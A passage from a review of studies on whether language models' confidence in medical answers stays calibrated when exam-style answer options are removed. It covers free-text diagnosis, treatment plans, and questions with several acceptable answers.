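By a rough calculation, such clues could raise an exam score by up to about 10 points. A model that can answer half the questions without clues and guesses at random on the rest scores 62.5% with four options. If clues raise its accuracy on the rest from 25% to 44%, it scores 72%. Removing the options would remove this gain. The true gain is probably smaller, because clues are likely to work best on questions the model could have answered anyway. For a model that can already answer 86% of the questions without clues, the same calculation gives less than 3 points.

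The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether models have higher confidence in an answer when the options reveal it. The increase would be justified on the exam, but not on free-text questions, which lack those options.

#### Consistency across versions of a question

If a model relies on the form of a question, changing the form should change its answers. *ReMedQA* has seven versions of every question:

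- the standard multiple-choice question
- the right answer always in position D
- no option letters
- Roman numerals in place of letters
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- the right option replaced with "None of the provided options"
- free text

Cocchieri and colleagues report two measures. ReCon is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in all seven versions, right or wrong. ReAcc is the share it gets right in all seven.

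GPT-5-mini averaged 84% accuracy over the seven versions, but its ReCon was 63% and its ReAcc 58%. Both scores depend heavily on the "None of the provided options" version. GPT-5-mini got only 64% of those questions right, so its ReAcc could not exceed 64%, however well it did on the other versions. Changes in labelling and layout lowered the larger models' performance much less.

Small models were far less consistent. Llama3-Med42-8B had a ReAcc of 13% and MedGemma-4B had 3%. Medical training didn't reliably help, since two of the three medical models were less consistent than the general models they came from. The third, Llama3-Med42-8B, was more consistent than Llama-3-8B, which had a ReAcc of 9%.

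These results matter for confidence measured by sample consistency, because a model may give the same answer ten times to one version of a question and a different answer to another version. Repeating one version won't reveal that. But each version was run only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Assuming that one option is right

On a multiple-choice exam, the right answer is always among the options. Chhikara told the models this in the prompt, and they rarely declined to answer when given options. On SimpleQA, the judge marked 33% of Gemma-2-9B's free-text replies as not attempting an answer, compared with 2% when it had options.

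Clinicians can't guarantee that the diagnoses they list include the correct one. Suppose a doctor who hasn't thought of miliaria asks whether the man's blisters are shingles, a drug reaction or bullous pemphigoid. In the earlier example, the model gave those three diagnoses a combined probability of only 20%. If half of that was on a drug reaction, a model that assumed the list was complete would report 50% confidence in a diagnosis it should give 10%.

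#### Removing the right answer from medical questions

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this assumption on their 500 MedMCQA questions by replacing the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counting that as the correct choice.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, right answer removed |
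|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

The models usually chose one of the wrong answers. GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, while GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 3 to 5 points. The two open models became more confident. The share of answers that were wrong but given with at least 80% confidence rose from 3% to 19% for GPT-5 and from 18% to 43% for GPT-4o.

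The low rate of choosing "insufficient information" is harder to interpret. The researchers removed the correct answer but left the facts in the question unchanged. A model that could work out the answer could therefore detect that the information was sufficient, which made "insufficient information" false too, even though it was scored as correct. This may be why GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions, chose that option only half as often as GPT-4o. The failure to lower confidence is better evidence of a problem, because a model that had detected that the right answer was missing had little reason to have 86% confidence in its choice.

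LLaMA-3-8B's token probabilities were very different from its stated confidence. The letter it chose had an average probability of 28%, close to the 25% each letter would have if the probability were split evenly among the four. Tahermazandarani and colleagues don't report letter probabilities for the original questions, so it isn't clear that removing the answer caused the low probability.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the answer options the same and added warnings that some clinical details might be missing or ambiguous. The strongest warning lowered mean confidence by about one point for GPT-5 and GPT-4o and by four for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but again no facts were missing. A test of missing information would have to delete findings from the case. Accuracy also hardly changed, and GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident,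 so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse.

#### "None of the above"

Unlike "insufficient information", "None of the provided options" is true when the right answer is missing. It still caused the largest loss of accuracy in *ReMedQA*. GPT-5-mini fell from about 90% to 64% and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 89% to 55%. MedGemma-4B fell from about 65% to 6%, well below chance, so it must have almost never chosen the option.

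Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found the same weakness on general questions from MMLU. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, the average accuracy of 28 models fell from 74% to 35%. When it replaced a wrong answer, accuracy fell only to 67%. In an older experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score on such questions also fell, from 61% to 42%.

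The researchers measured confidence for only one model, GPT-4o-mini, using the probability of its chosen letter. Confidence fell by an average of 3 points, while accuracy fell from 89% to 49%. The accuracy figures come from a prompt that asked for reasoning, and the confidence figures seem to come from one that asked for an immediate answer, so the difference between them isn't a proper measure of overconfidence. But the difference in prompts is unlikely to fully explain why accuracy fell so much more than confidence.

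Performance dropped least on mathematics questions. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate an answer before using the options, and then find that its answer isn't among them. On questions that require weighing the options, it has no calculated answer to compare them with. Medical exams contain both kinds of question, such as calculating a drug dose and choosing the best next test for a patient, which usually can't be done by calculation.

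Training can change this behaviour. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on examples with a "None of the above" option, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on questions where that option was right, but fell from 64% to 55% where it was wrong. The model had partly learned to choose "None of the above" more often, although the gain was larger than the loss.

### Does reasoning before choosing raise confidence?

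Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found that models become more confident in their answers when they explain their reasoning first. They ran seven models on the general MMLU questions twice, once asking for only a letter and once asking for step-by-step reasoning before the letter, and compared the probability of the chosen letter.

Reasoning raised confidence in all seven models, and raised it more when the answer was wrong. A ceiling effect may explain part of that difference, because right answers started with higher confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) got worse for five models, going from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B. It improved for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which also became more accurate. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, ECE got worse for all seven, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Accuracy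 on those questions was identical, so the extra confidence must have come from the reasoning.

One of their examples is a medical question that asks which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The correct answer is bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat. The model chose bradycardia even though its reasoning had wrongly described it as a symptom. Its confidence was still about 10 points higher than when it had answered without reasoning.

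Fu and colleagues suggest that a model assigns a high probability to whatever follows naturally from its own text. Once the model has argued for an option, the letter mostly repeats that conclusion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found models more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Neither explanation requires answer options, and the name of a disease could follow from the model's reasoning just as a letter does. But every question Fu and colleagues asked had options, so their experiment can't show whether the effect persists in free text.

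It may also depend on how researchers measure confidence. A model that reasons afresh on each of ten runs can reach different diagnoses, which lowers its sample consistency even if its confidence within each run is close to 100%. Stated confidence may behave differently. In the life-expectancy test, which had no answer options, overconfidence grew much less with difficulty in the five reasoning models than in the other six. The five reasoning models were trained in extended reasoning, whereas Fu and colleagues prompted older models to think step by step, so the two results don't contradict each other.

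## Free-text diagnosis and treatment choice graded by physicians

Nearly all the free-text results so far rely on a model to grade the answers. In a 2024 study, physicians graded the answers, and the researchers compared several measures of confidence on the same questions. The four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-70B and Llama3-70B) are long out of date, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models. The differences between confidence measures, and between diagnosis and treatment, may be a better guide.

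Of the 723 questions, 418 came from the parts of the American licensing exam in MedQA that emphasise clinical reasoning, with the answer options removed. Among these, 179 asked for a diagnosis and 239 for a treatment. Another 200 were case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cut off before the expert's interpretation, and the expert's diagnosis served as the reference answer. The last 105 were new scenarios modelled on difficult cases from hospital wards, 54 on diagnosis and 51 on treatment. The "treatment" label is loose, since one of the sample questions in the treatment prompt asks for the next test.

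In most runs, the models reasoned first and then gave a short answer. For the journal cases, the answer had to be a single specific diagnosis of fewer than ten words. Two blinded physicians graded each answer, and a third settled any disagreement. They accepted an answer only if it was as correct and as specific as the reference. The graders agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Philipp and colleagues found a lower average kappa, 0.61, between pairs of physicians grading flashcards.

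| Model | Accuracy, journal cases | Accuracy, exam questions | Accuracy, new scenarios | Best consistency AUROC, diagnosis | Best consistency AUROC, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32% | 69% | 62% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 49% | 51% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-70B | 26% | 48% | 55% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama2-70B | 14% | 22% | 21% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The last two columns show the best result from several versions of sample consistency. Picking the best version after seeing the results makes the method look slightly better than it is.

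### Which measure of confidence worked best

To measure sample consistency, the researchers asked each model every question 15 times and measured agreement among the answers in two ways. In one, GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 agreed with it. In the other, a program measured how similar the answers' wording was. Sample consistency was generally the best method. The two exceptions were Llama3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did better, and Llama2 on treatment, where token probability did better.

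Stated confidence was too high almost everywhere. Each model was shown its own answer and rated it from 0 to 100. The prompt asked for the answer's "uncertainty" but defined 100 as definitely certain, so a model could easily have reversed the scale. That would turn high confidence into a low number, so it can't explain the overconfidence, though it may have weakened the ranking of answers by confidence.

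Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability outperformed stated confidence on exams, but it lost this advantage on free-text questions. On diagnosis, its AUROC reached 0.70 only for GPT-3.5, and it did worse than stated confidence for the two newer models.

Token probabilities may have been less informative in free text because most answers there followed written reasoning, rather than because the options were missing. Bentegeac and colleagues recorded the probability of a letter that the model gave immediately, whereas most of the free-text answers came after a written rationale. Fu and colleagues showed that reasoning first raises the probability of the chosen letter, especially when that letter is wrong. Reasoning could have had the same effect on free-text answers.

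Counting how many answers agreed was the best-calibrated form of sample consistency on diagnosis. If 12 of the 15 answers agreed, 80% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that they were right. This is hard to reconcile with the paired test by Testoni and Calixto, in which repeated free-text answers agreed far more than their accuracy justified. The two studies converted agreement into confidence differently, and the models in the paired test answered without extended reasoning. A model that reasons through the case again on each run has more chances to reach a different diagnosis, which would lower its measured confidence on hard cases. If that is the explanation, overconfidence in free text depends partly on whether a hospital runs the model with extended reasoning.

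### Why similarity scores ranked answers but were badly calibrated

The text-similarity version had the highest AUROC but poor calibration. It uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The program combines the similarities of all 15 answers into one score. Nearly all of these scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0. "Miliaria crystallina" and "shingles" are different diagnoses, but both are short names of skin conditions, and an embedding model may place them close together. A model that gives several different diagnoses can therefore still score above 0.8.

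An invented example with 100 answers shows what follows.

| Similarity score | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.91 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 0.82 | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The AUROC is 0.77, as good as GPT-3.5's on diagnosis. But the average score is 0.89 and only 44 answers are right, so the ECE is 0.45. The scores are not probabilities of being right, and a clinician who read 0.82 as an 82% chance would be wrong about most of those patients. The researchers recommend the scores only to users who have graded reference cases for relabelling them. They recommend the agreement count to everyone else.

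### Is confidence less useful for treatment?

Nearly every measure separated right answers from wrong ones better for diagnosis than for treatment. The exception was one of the two embedding models when applied to Llama3. The researchers suggest that training data may contain more text about diagnosis than about treatment, or that treatment questions often have several partly correct answers.

The choice of questions may also explain the difference between diagnosis and treatment. All 200 journal cases asked for a diagnosis, and they were much harder than the rest, so only the diagnosis questions mixed easy and hard ones. Such a mixture can raise AUROC by itself, as it may have done for the open questions about medical images.

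A rough calculation shows how much the mixture of question sets could matter. Suppose a confidence score depends only on whether a question is a journal case, and is lower if it is. If GPT-4's accuracy on diagnosis matched its overall accuracy in each set, this score would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on the diagnosis questions. A score that differed only between the two treatment sets would have an AUROC of about 0.52. GPT-4's actual AUROCs were 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment, so the mixture could easily account for the difference.

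It can't account for Llama2's much larger difference, 0.77 on diagnosis against 0.56 on treatment. Llama2 did badly on all three sets, and the same calculation gives it only 0.57 on diagnosis. The advantage for diagnosis may therefore be real for some models, but a fair test would compare diagnosis and treatment questions of similar difficulty.

Results on a larger set of specialist exam questions suggest the opposite. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 1,600 questions from the British membership exams in obstetrics and gynaecology into short-answer questions for GPT-4o. The questions came from a private collection, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. A language model sorted them by whether they tested factual knowledge or clinical reasoning.

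GPT-4o got 56% of the knowledge questions right and 39% of the reasoning ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on knowledge and 0.77 on reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, did worse on both, at 0.67 and 0.66. These results show that confidence can rank answers about as well on a harder clinical task as on an easier factual one, although not all the reasoning questions were about treatment.

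#### A near-perfect score from three specialists

A language model graded the answers behind those figures. When three specialists graded the answers to 105 randomly chosen questions, the AUROC for semantic entropy rose to 0.97. Penny-Dimri and colleagues take this as a sign that the automatic grading understated how well the method works.

That figure may be unreliable. The specialists saw the ten answers already sorted into groups and judged whether each group's meaning matched the reference answer. The sorting fully succeeded on only 30% of questions, where each group had a single meaning that no other group shared. A group with mixed meanings is hard to mark as correct even if it contains the right answer, and sorting answers into several groups creates more chances for such mistakes.

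The grades fit this explanation. When all ten answers formed one group, the specialists marked 90% of the groups correct. When the answers formed two groups, they marked 11% of the larger groups correct, but 37% of the single answers with the lowest perplexity on the same questions. With three groups, the figures were 0% and 50%. So the number of groups, which largely determines semantic entropy, may also have affected whether an answer was marked correct. The 0.76 for the full set is probably more reliable, even though those answers were graded automatically.

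### What these results can show about transfer

Neither study ran the same model on the same questions with the options shown, so neither can show how much removing the options changes calibration. The 2024 researchers could easily have done this for their 418 exam questions, since the options already existed and grading a letter answer doesn't require a physician. For the journal cases, someone would have had to write plausible wrong answers.

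The nearest comparison for the British questions is an earlier version of ChatGPT, which answered the original collection with its multiple-choice options. It got 72% right on the first part of the exam and about half on the second, while GPT-4o got 58% and 43% in free text. The earlier model's median stated confidence was 70% for both right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy on free-text answers therefore seems to have separated right from wrong much better than stated confidence did on multiple-choice answers. Both the model and the measure changed, so this comparison can't show that free text improves discrimination, but it suggests that the choice of measure can matter more than the format.

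Sample consistency gives similar results for newer models that do see answer options. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) ran each of 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times. The share of runs that agreed had an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.74 for GPT-5, 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4o. In the 2024 study, the best free-text version of sample consistency for each model had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79 on diagnosis and between 0.56 and 0.75 on treatment. Agreement between runs may keep much of its ability to rank answers when there are no options, but the two studies tested different models on different tasks, and with 94 cases, each AUROC in the 2026 study is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

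Han and colleagues began with 330 cases and dropped 236 because they had no answer options, "to maintain measurement reliability". This makes agreement easier to count, but it also removes the cases that could have tested the model's confidence on free-text answers.

The 2024 results are better evidence about methods than about the level of confidence. Stated confidence was too high in free text, but it is often too high on exams as well. Bentegeac and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average calibration error on exam questions was under ten percentage points for both stated confidence and token probability. The free-text study didn't include GPT-4o, so we can't tell from comparing the two results how much of the overconfidence came from removing the answer options.

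### Newer models and patients' photographs

The most useful recent test of stated confidence is *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026), which used photographs that people took of their own skin. For each of 318 cases, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash named up to three conditions in their own words and rated their confidence in each condition from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had already done the same. A diagnosis counted as right if at least one of the dermatologists had listed it.

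Even by this generous standard, the models were overconfident. Dermatologists had listed 67% of the diagnoses that Gemini rated 5 out of 5 and 47% of those that GPT-4o-mini did. Treating 5 out of 5 as 100% is a convention, and a doctor who chose "5" might not mean complete certainty. But about half of GPT-4o-mini's top-rated diagnoses were ones no dermatologist had listed, so its top rating is a poor basis for skipping review.

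The models' ratings rose with accuracy when Dolphin and Knowles pooled first, second and third choices. This is limited evidence that the ratings separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, because a model naturally rates its third choice lower than its first, and third choices are usually wrong. For a gate to work, the ratings must differ between reliable and unreliable first diagnoses across patients. On first diagnoses, each model's ratings averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and hardly varied from case to case. Their correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude.

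A low correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were uninformative, because a case that is hard for dermatologists may not be hard for a model. The reference diagnoses are also uncertain. On 78 of the less clear-cut cases, one dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of the other two only 29% of the time, and Gemini did equally well. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence must therefore come from disagreement among the doctors.

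*DDx-TRACE* (2026) used harder cases and asked for probabilities instead of ratings. Models requested brain and spine scans one at a time and ended with four possible diagnoses whose probabilities added up to 100%. The published scores imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro put an average of about 25% on diagnoses that were neither correct nor acceptable alternatives, GPT-5.4 about 41% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 44%. Physicians had checked the grading criteria, but a language model applied them. A calibrated model should spread its probability when a case is unclear, so putting some on a wrong diagnosis isn't itself miscalibration.

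Longer answers don't obviously make a model's confidence more reliable. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between models' certainty and their accuracy was at most 0.124. Expressed confidence was high in 88% of the models' worst errors (62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok).

### Seizure descriptions and hospital notes

Exam questions and published cases are tidier than real health records. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) objects to earlier work on sample consistency because answering questions differs from working with such records.

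In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested eight older models on 1,269 published descriptions of epileptic seizures, which are somewhat closer to medical records. From a phrase such as "right upper limb ballistic-like movement", the models had to work out where in the brain the seizure began. The reference answer was the region whose surgical removal had stopped the patient's seizures.

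The clinical descriptions were free text, but the models divided their confidence among seven named brain regions, so the task was in effect a multiple-choice question with seven options. The researchers had also corrected the spelling, expanded abbreviations and removed uninformative words. The study can show how models perform on clinical descriptions, but not whether their confidence is still reliable when they must produce an answer without a list of options.

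Changes to the prompt affected confidence and accuracy by different amounts. Dani and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed regions and false alarms. Telling GPT-4 that it was an expert epileptologist instead of an AI assistant raised its F1 by 14% and its confidence by 9%, although this added no information about the patient. The same change raised Mixtral-8×7B's F1 by 4% and its confidence by 8%.

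GPT-4 and Mixtral both had an F1 of about 52% without examples or step-by-step instructions. Two clinicians scored 49% and 47% on a sample of 81 descriptions. But a clinical expert graded 57% of GPT-4's explanations as fully correct and only 30% of Mixtral's. As in the Spanish residency exam, picking the right answer from a list was weak evidence of sound reasoning.

A model reading hospital notes may also need to recognise when the evidence doesn't settle the diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested this on notes from MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records. The best model without training on the task recognised diagnostic uncertainty correctly only 6% of the time, while trained models reached 59% to 66%. The size of the gain suggests that some of the early failures occurred because the models hadn't been shown what the researchers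 counted as uncertain. It also shows that models can learn to flag an unsettled diagnosis, which a single percentage attached to a diagnosis doesn't do.

### Doctors' confidence on hard cases

Doctors also fail to lower their confidence enough on hard cases. In a 2013 study, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the history, examination and test results in stages, and after each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

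| Cases | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points if 10 means 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 | 17 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 | 58 |

The doctors' accuracy fell by nearly 50 points and their confidence by only 8. Per point of accuracy lost, their confidence fell about as little as GPT-5.1's did when Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options. The comparison is loose because the doctors got different cases, while GPT-5.1 got the same questions without options, and because GPT-5.1's confidence was measured by agreement between answers. Four cases are also too few to show how doctors do in general.

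Still, the doctors' results show that a large overconfidence gap on hard free-text cases isn't unique to language models. The gap can also occur without taking away a list of options, since the doctors never had one. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the reasoning models o1 (from OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1 were also overconfident, giving answers that were too consistent for their low accuracy. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

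A hospital that refers uncertain cases to clinicians will send them many of the harder ones, where their own confidence may be least reliable. In the 2013 study, more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could stop them from finding their mistake. But the doctors asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, which suggests they noticed the difficulty even though their confidence ratings barely changed.

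## Management plans with more than one acceptable answer

A management plan is harder to mark than a diagnosis, which is usually either right or wrong once graders have settled how specific it must be. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an uncomplicated urinary infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice about when to come back. An unnecessary scan, an opioid for the pain or a referral to the emergency department would count against it.

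When more than one antibiotic would work, two different plans can both be right. A plan can also be partly right, for example if it names a suitable drug but leaves out follow-up advice. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, but the expected calibration error (ECE) counts every wrong answer the same. An exam question avoids these problems by asking for one decision and listing only one acceptable option.

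### Accuracy depends on what counts as a right plan

Wu and colleagues had 31 AI systems recommend actions for 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and a system's score was the same whichever of two equivalent antibiotics it chose.

LiSA 1.0, which looks up medical references before answering, recommended every highly appropriate action in 67% of cases, the highest share of any system. It was also among the five systems that made severely harmful errors in the fewest cases, roughly one in ten. If it had reported 90% confidence in every plan, that confidence would be about right when a correct plan only has to avoid severely harmful errors, but 23 points too high when it must include every highly appropriate action.

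A system's score on MedQA exam questions did not correlate significantly with completeness or with a safety score that weighted errors by harm. It did correlate with how well the system avoided actions of uncertain value (r = 0.51). The study compared at most 31 systems, so it could have missed modest correlations.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure confidence. No study appears to compare a model's confidence in full management plans with physicians' grades of those plans. The closest evidence comes from simpler questions with several right answers.

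### Three antibiotics, all of them right

Suppose a model answers the urinary infection case ten times. It names nitrofurantoin in four runs, fosfomycin in three and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in three, and specialists consider all three drugs equally acceptable for this patient. The names mean different things, so semantic entropy puts them in three groups:

$$SE=-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 1.09$$

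This can be converted into a confidence figure with $e^{-SE}$, which is 1 when all the runs agree and 34% here. Using the share of runs in the largest group instead gives 40%. Every answer is right, so the model looks 60 to 66 points underconfident.

An exam version might list nitrofurantoin alongside a scan, an opioid and an emergency referral. The model would pick nitrofurantoin all ten times, so its confidence and accuracy would both be 100%. Removing the options would lower its confidence but not change its accuracy, the reverse of what happened in Testoni and Calixto's paired test.

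A gate with an 80% threshold would refer the antibiotic answer to a clinician unnecessarily, which wastes time but doesn't hurt the patient. Lowering the threshold to let such answers through would be more dangerous, because it could also let wrong answers through. If ten runs split four, three and three between miliaria, shingles and a drug reaction, confidence is also 34%, but at least six of the answers are wrong. Failing to separate disagreement among acceptable answers from this kind may have contributed to the weaker discrimination for treatment in the physician-graded study.

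*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) combines the prescription probabilities from several versions of a prompt and uses how concentrated they are to decide when to defer to a doctor. If two epilepsy drugs suit a patient equally well, an even split between them could be mistaken for doubt.

### What happens as right answers multiply

In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on MACE, a set of 12,000 non-clinical factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for a person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the wording.

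The study compared 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine older models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The table shows three of these measures for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement among 20 runs | Semantic entropy, as confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 60.8% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 49.7% | 93.1% |
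| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 92.3% |

When questions had six right answers instead of one, accuracy was 14 points higher and agreement among the model's answers was 15 points lower, so agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. The model's stated confidence was far too high throughout, although the gap between it and accuracy narrowed from 47 points to 31 because accuracy improved. The underconfidence therefore comes from measuring confidence by how much the answers vary, and a hospital that asked this model how sure it was would still get an inflated figure.

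Judged by its confidence from semantic entropy, the model was 13 points overconfident on questions with one right answer and about 17 points underconfident on those with six. These errors largely cancelled out in the average over all four kinds of question, so the model looked well calibrated, with 53% confidence and 56% accuracy. A test that mixed diagnosis and treatment questions could produce the same misleading average.

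Agreement usually fell more for larger models. From questions with one right answer to questions with six, it fell by 15 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 18 for GPT-4o and 4 for GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models can produce more of the right answers and alternate among them. If that is correct, current models may appear even less confident on questions with many acceptable answers.

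Measuring token probability instead of agreement doesn't avoid the effect, because right answers that begin with different words split the model's probability at the first token. P(True) is less affected because the model judges one proposed answer at a time. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell only from 79% to 75%.

#### Ranking answers in a mixed set

Because real clinical questions vary in how many acceptable answers they have, Wang and colleagues also pooled their questions and computed AUROC, again for Llama-3.1-70B.

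| Measure | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Summed probability (their remedy) | 0.81 | 0.77 |

AUROC falls because a right answer to a question with six acceptable answers often has lower confidence than a wrong answer to a question with only one. Agreement still ranks answers fairly well on mixed sets, with an AUROC of 0.75, so Wang and colleagues' claim that nearly all the methods "collapse" is too strong for these figures. The level of confidence deteriorated much more than its ranking did.

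#### Adding up the probabilities

Their remedy counts every answer the model considers likely, instead of only the most common one. If the three antibiotics have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the intuition is that the model should get credit for all three. The method draws 20 answers, groups them by meaning into groups $C_m$ and adds up the probability $p(s)$ of every sampled answer:

$$\mathrm{Conf}=\sum_m\sum_{s\in C_m}p(s)$$

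The sum has to use the original probabilities, because if the researchers first rescaled the groups to add up to 100%, every question would get the same total and AUROC would be 0.50. Grouping was unnecessary, because adding the probabilities of all 20 answers worked just as well.

The remedy scored slightly higher than plain agreement on the mixed set, 0.77 against 0.75. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, P(True) scored higher than the remedy, 0.77 against 0.74.

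The antibiotic example suggests why the gain isn't larger. The method adds an answer's probability each time the answer occurs, so ten runs would score 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.4. Ten runs that all named one drug with a probability of 1 would score 10. Dividing the probability among acceptable drugs still lowers the score considerably. Scores above 1 can't be read as probabilities, and Wang and colleagues tested the remedy only by AUROC, so its calibration is unknown.

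Three competing diagnoses with the same probabilities would also score 3.4, even though at most one is right. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing which answers are acceptable for this patient. Physicians could group interchangeable drugs in advance, which would reduce the entropy in the antibiotic example to zero. But if the patient were allergic to sulfa drugs, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would no longer belong in the group, and three of the ten runs would be wrong.

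MACE avoids this difficulty because its researchers could list every right answer. They name longer, open-ended answers as a next step.

### Confidence in each part of a plan

One alternative is to ask the model for its confidence in each action separately. A clinician could then accept the urine test and check only the drug. Each action is also easier to grade than the whole plan.

Separate confidence figures for each action don't combine easily into one for the whole plan. If each action has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a plan with five actions has a 77% chance ($0.95^5$) of being entirely right, and a plan with 14 has a 49% chance. The systems in Wu and colleagues' study averaged between 5 and 14 actions per case. Real errors aren't independent, because a wrong diagnosis can make the drug, the tests and the follow-up wrong together, so the whole plan is more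 likely to be right than multiplication suggests.

Confidence in each action also doesn't account for actions the model omitted. Omissions made up 77% of the severely harmful errors in Wu and colleagues' study. A model would need to give a separate probability that the plan is missing nothing essential, and that may be the hardest one to estimate.

### Confidence that a plan meets a scoring guide

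Many newer tests grade free-text answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes one such test, in which each criterion carries positive or negative points, so bad advice can lower a model's score. A model could state the probability that its plan will reach a given score. The plan either reaches that score or doesn't, so ECE and the Brier score would work as usual.

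Test designers still have to choose a passing score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, sets it at ten criteria because physicians' answers to 285 cases met 10.2 on average. The median was nine, so at least half of those answers would have failed. The paper warns that the threshold is not a universal standard of clinical safety.

A total score can also hide a dangerous mistake. *NPCBench* (2026) tests advice about nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 58.4, but the model judge found major errors in 14.6% of its answers and minor ones in 40.8%. The same answer often contained both sound and unsafe recommendations. If a model were 90% sure of reaching a passing score, that confidence would be a poor measure of its risk of making a major error.

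Measured accuracy also depends on whether omissions count as errors. In *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, 56.4% of the answers from ten models fully matched the reference on the main structured fields. Counting omitted details lowered this to 45.5%. The prompt hadn't explicitly asked for most of these details, and it limited the explanation to 50 words. The stricter rule alone would add about 11 points to any overconfidence gap.

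*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) measures the calibration of models that grade students' answers. This could help a hospital decide which grades to recheck, but it doesn't show whether the answering model's confidence matched the quality of its answer.

### Agreement with a panel of experts

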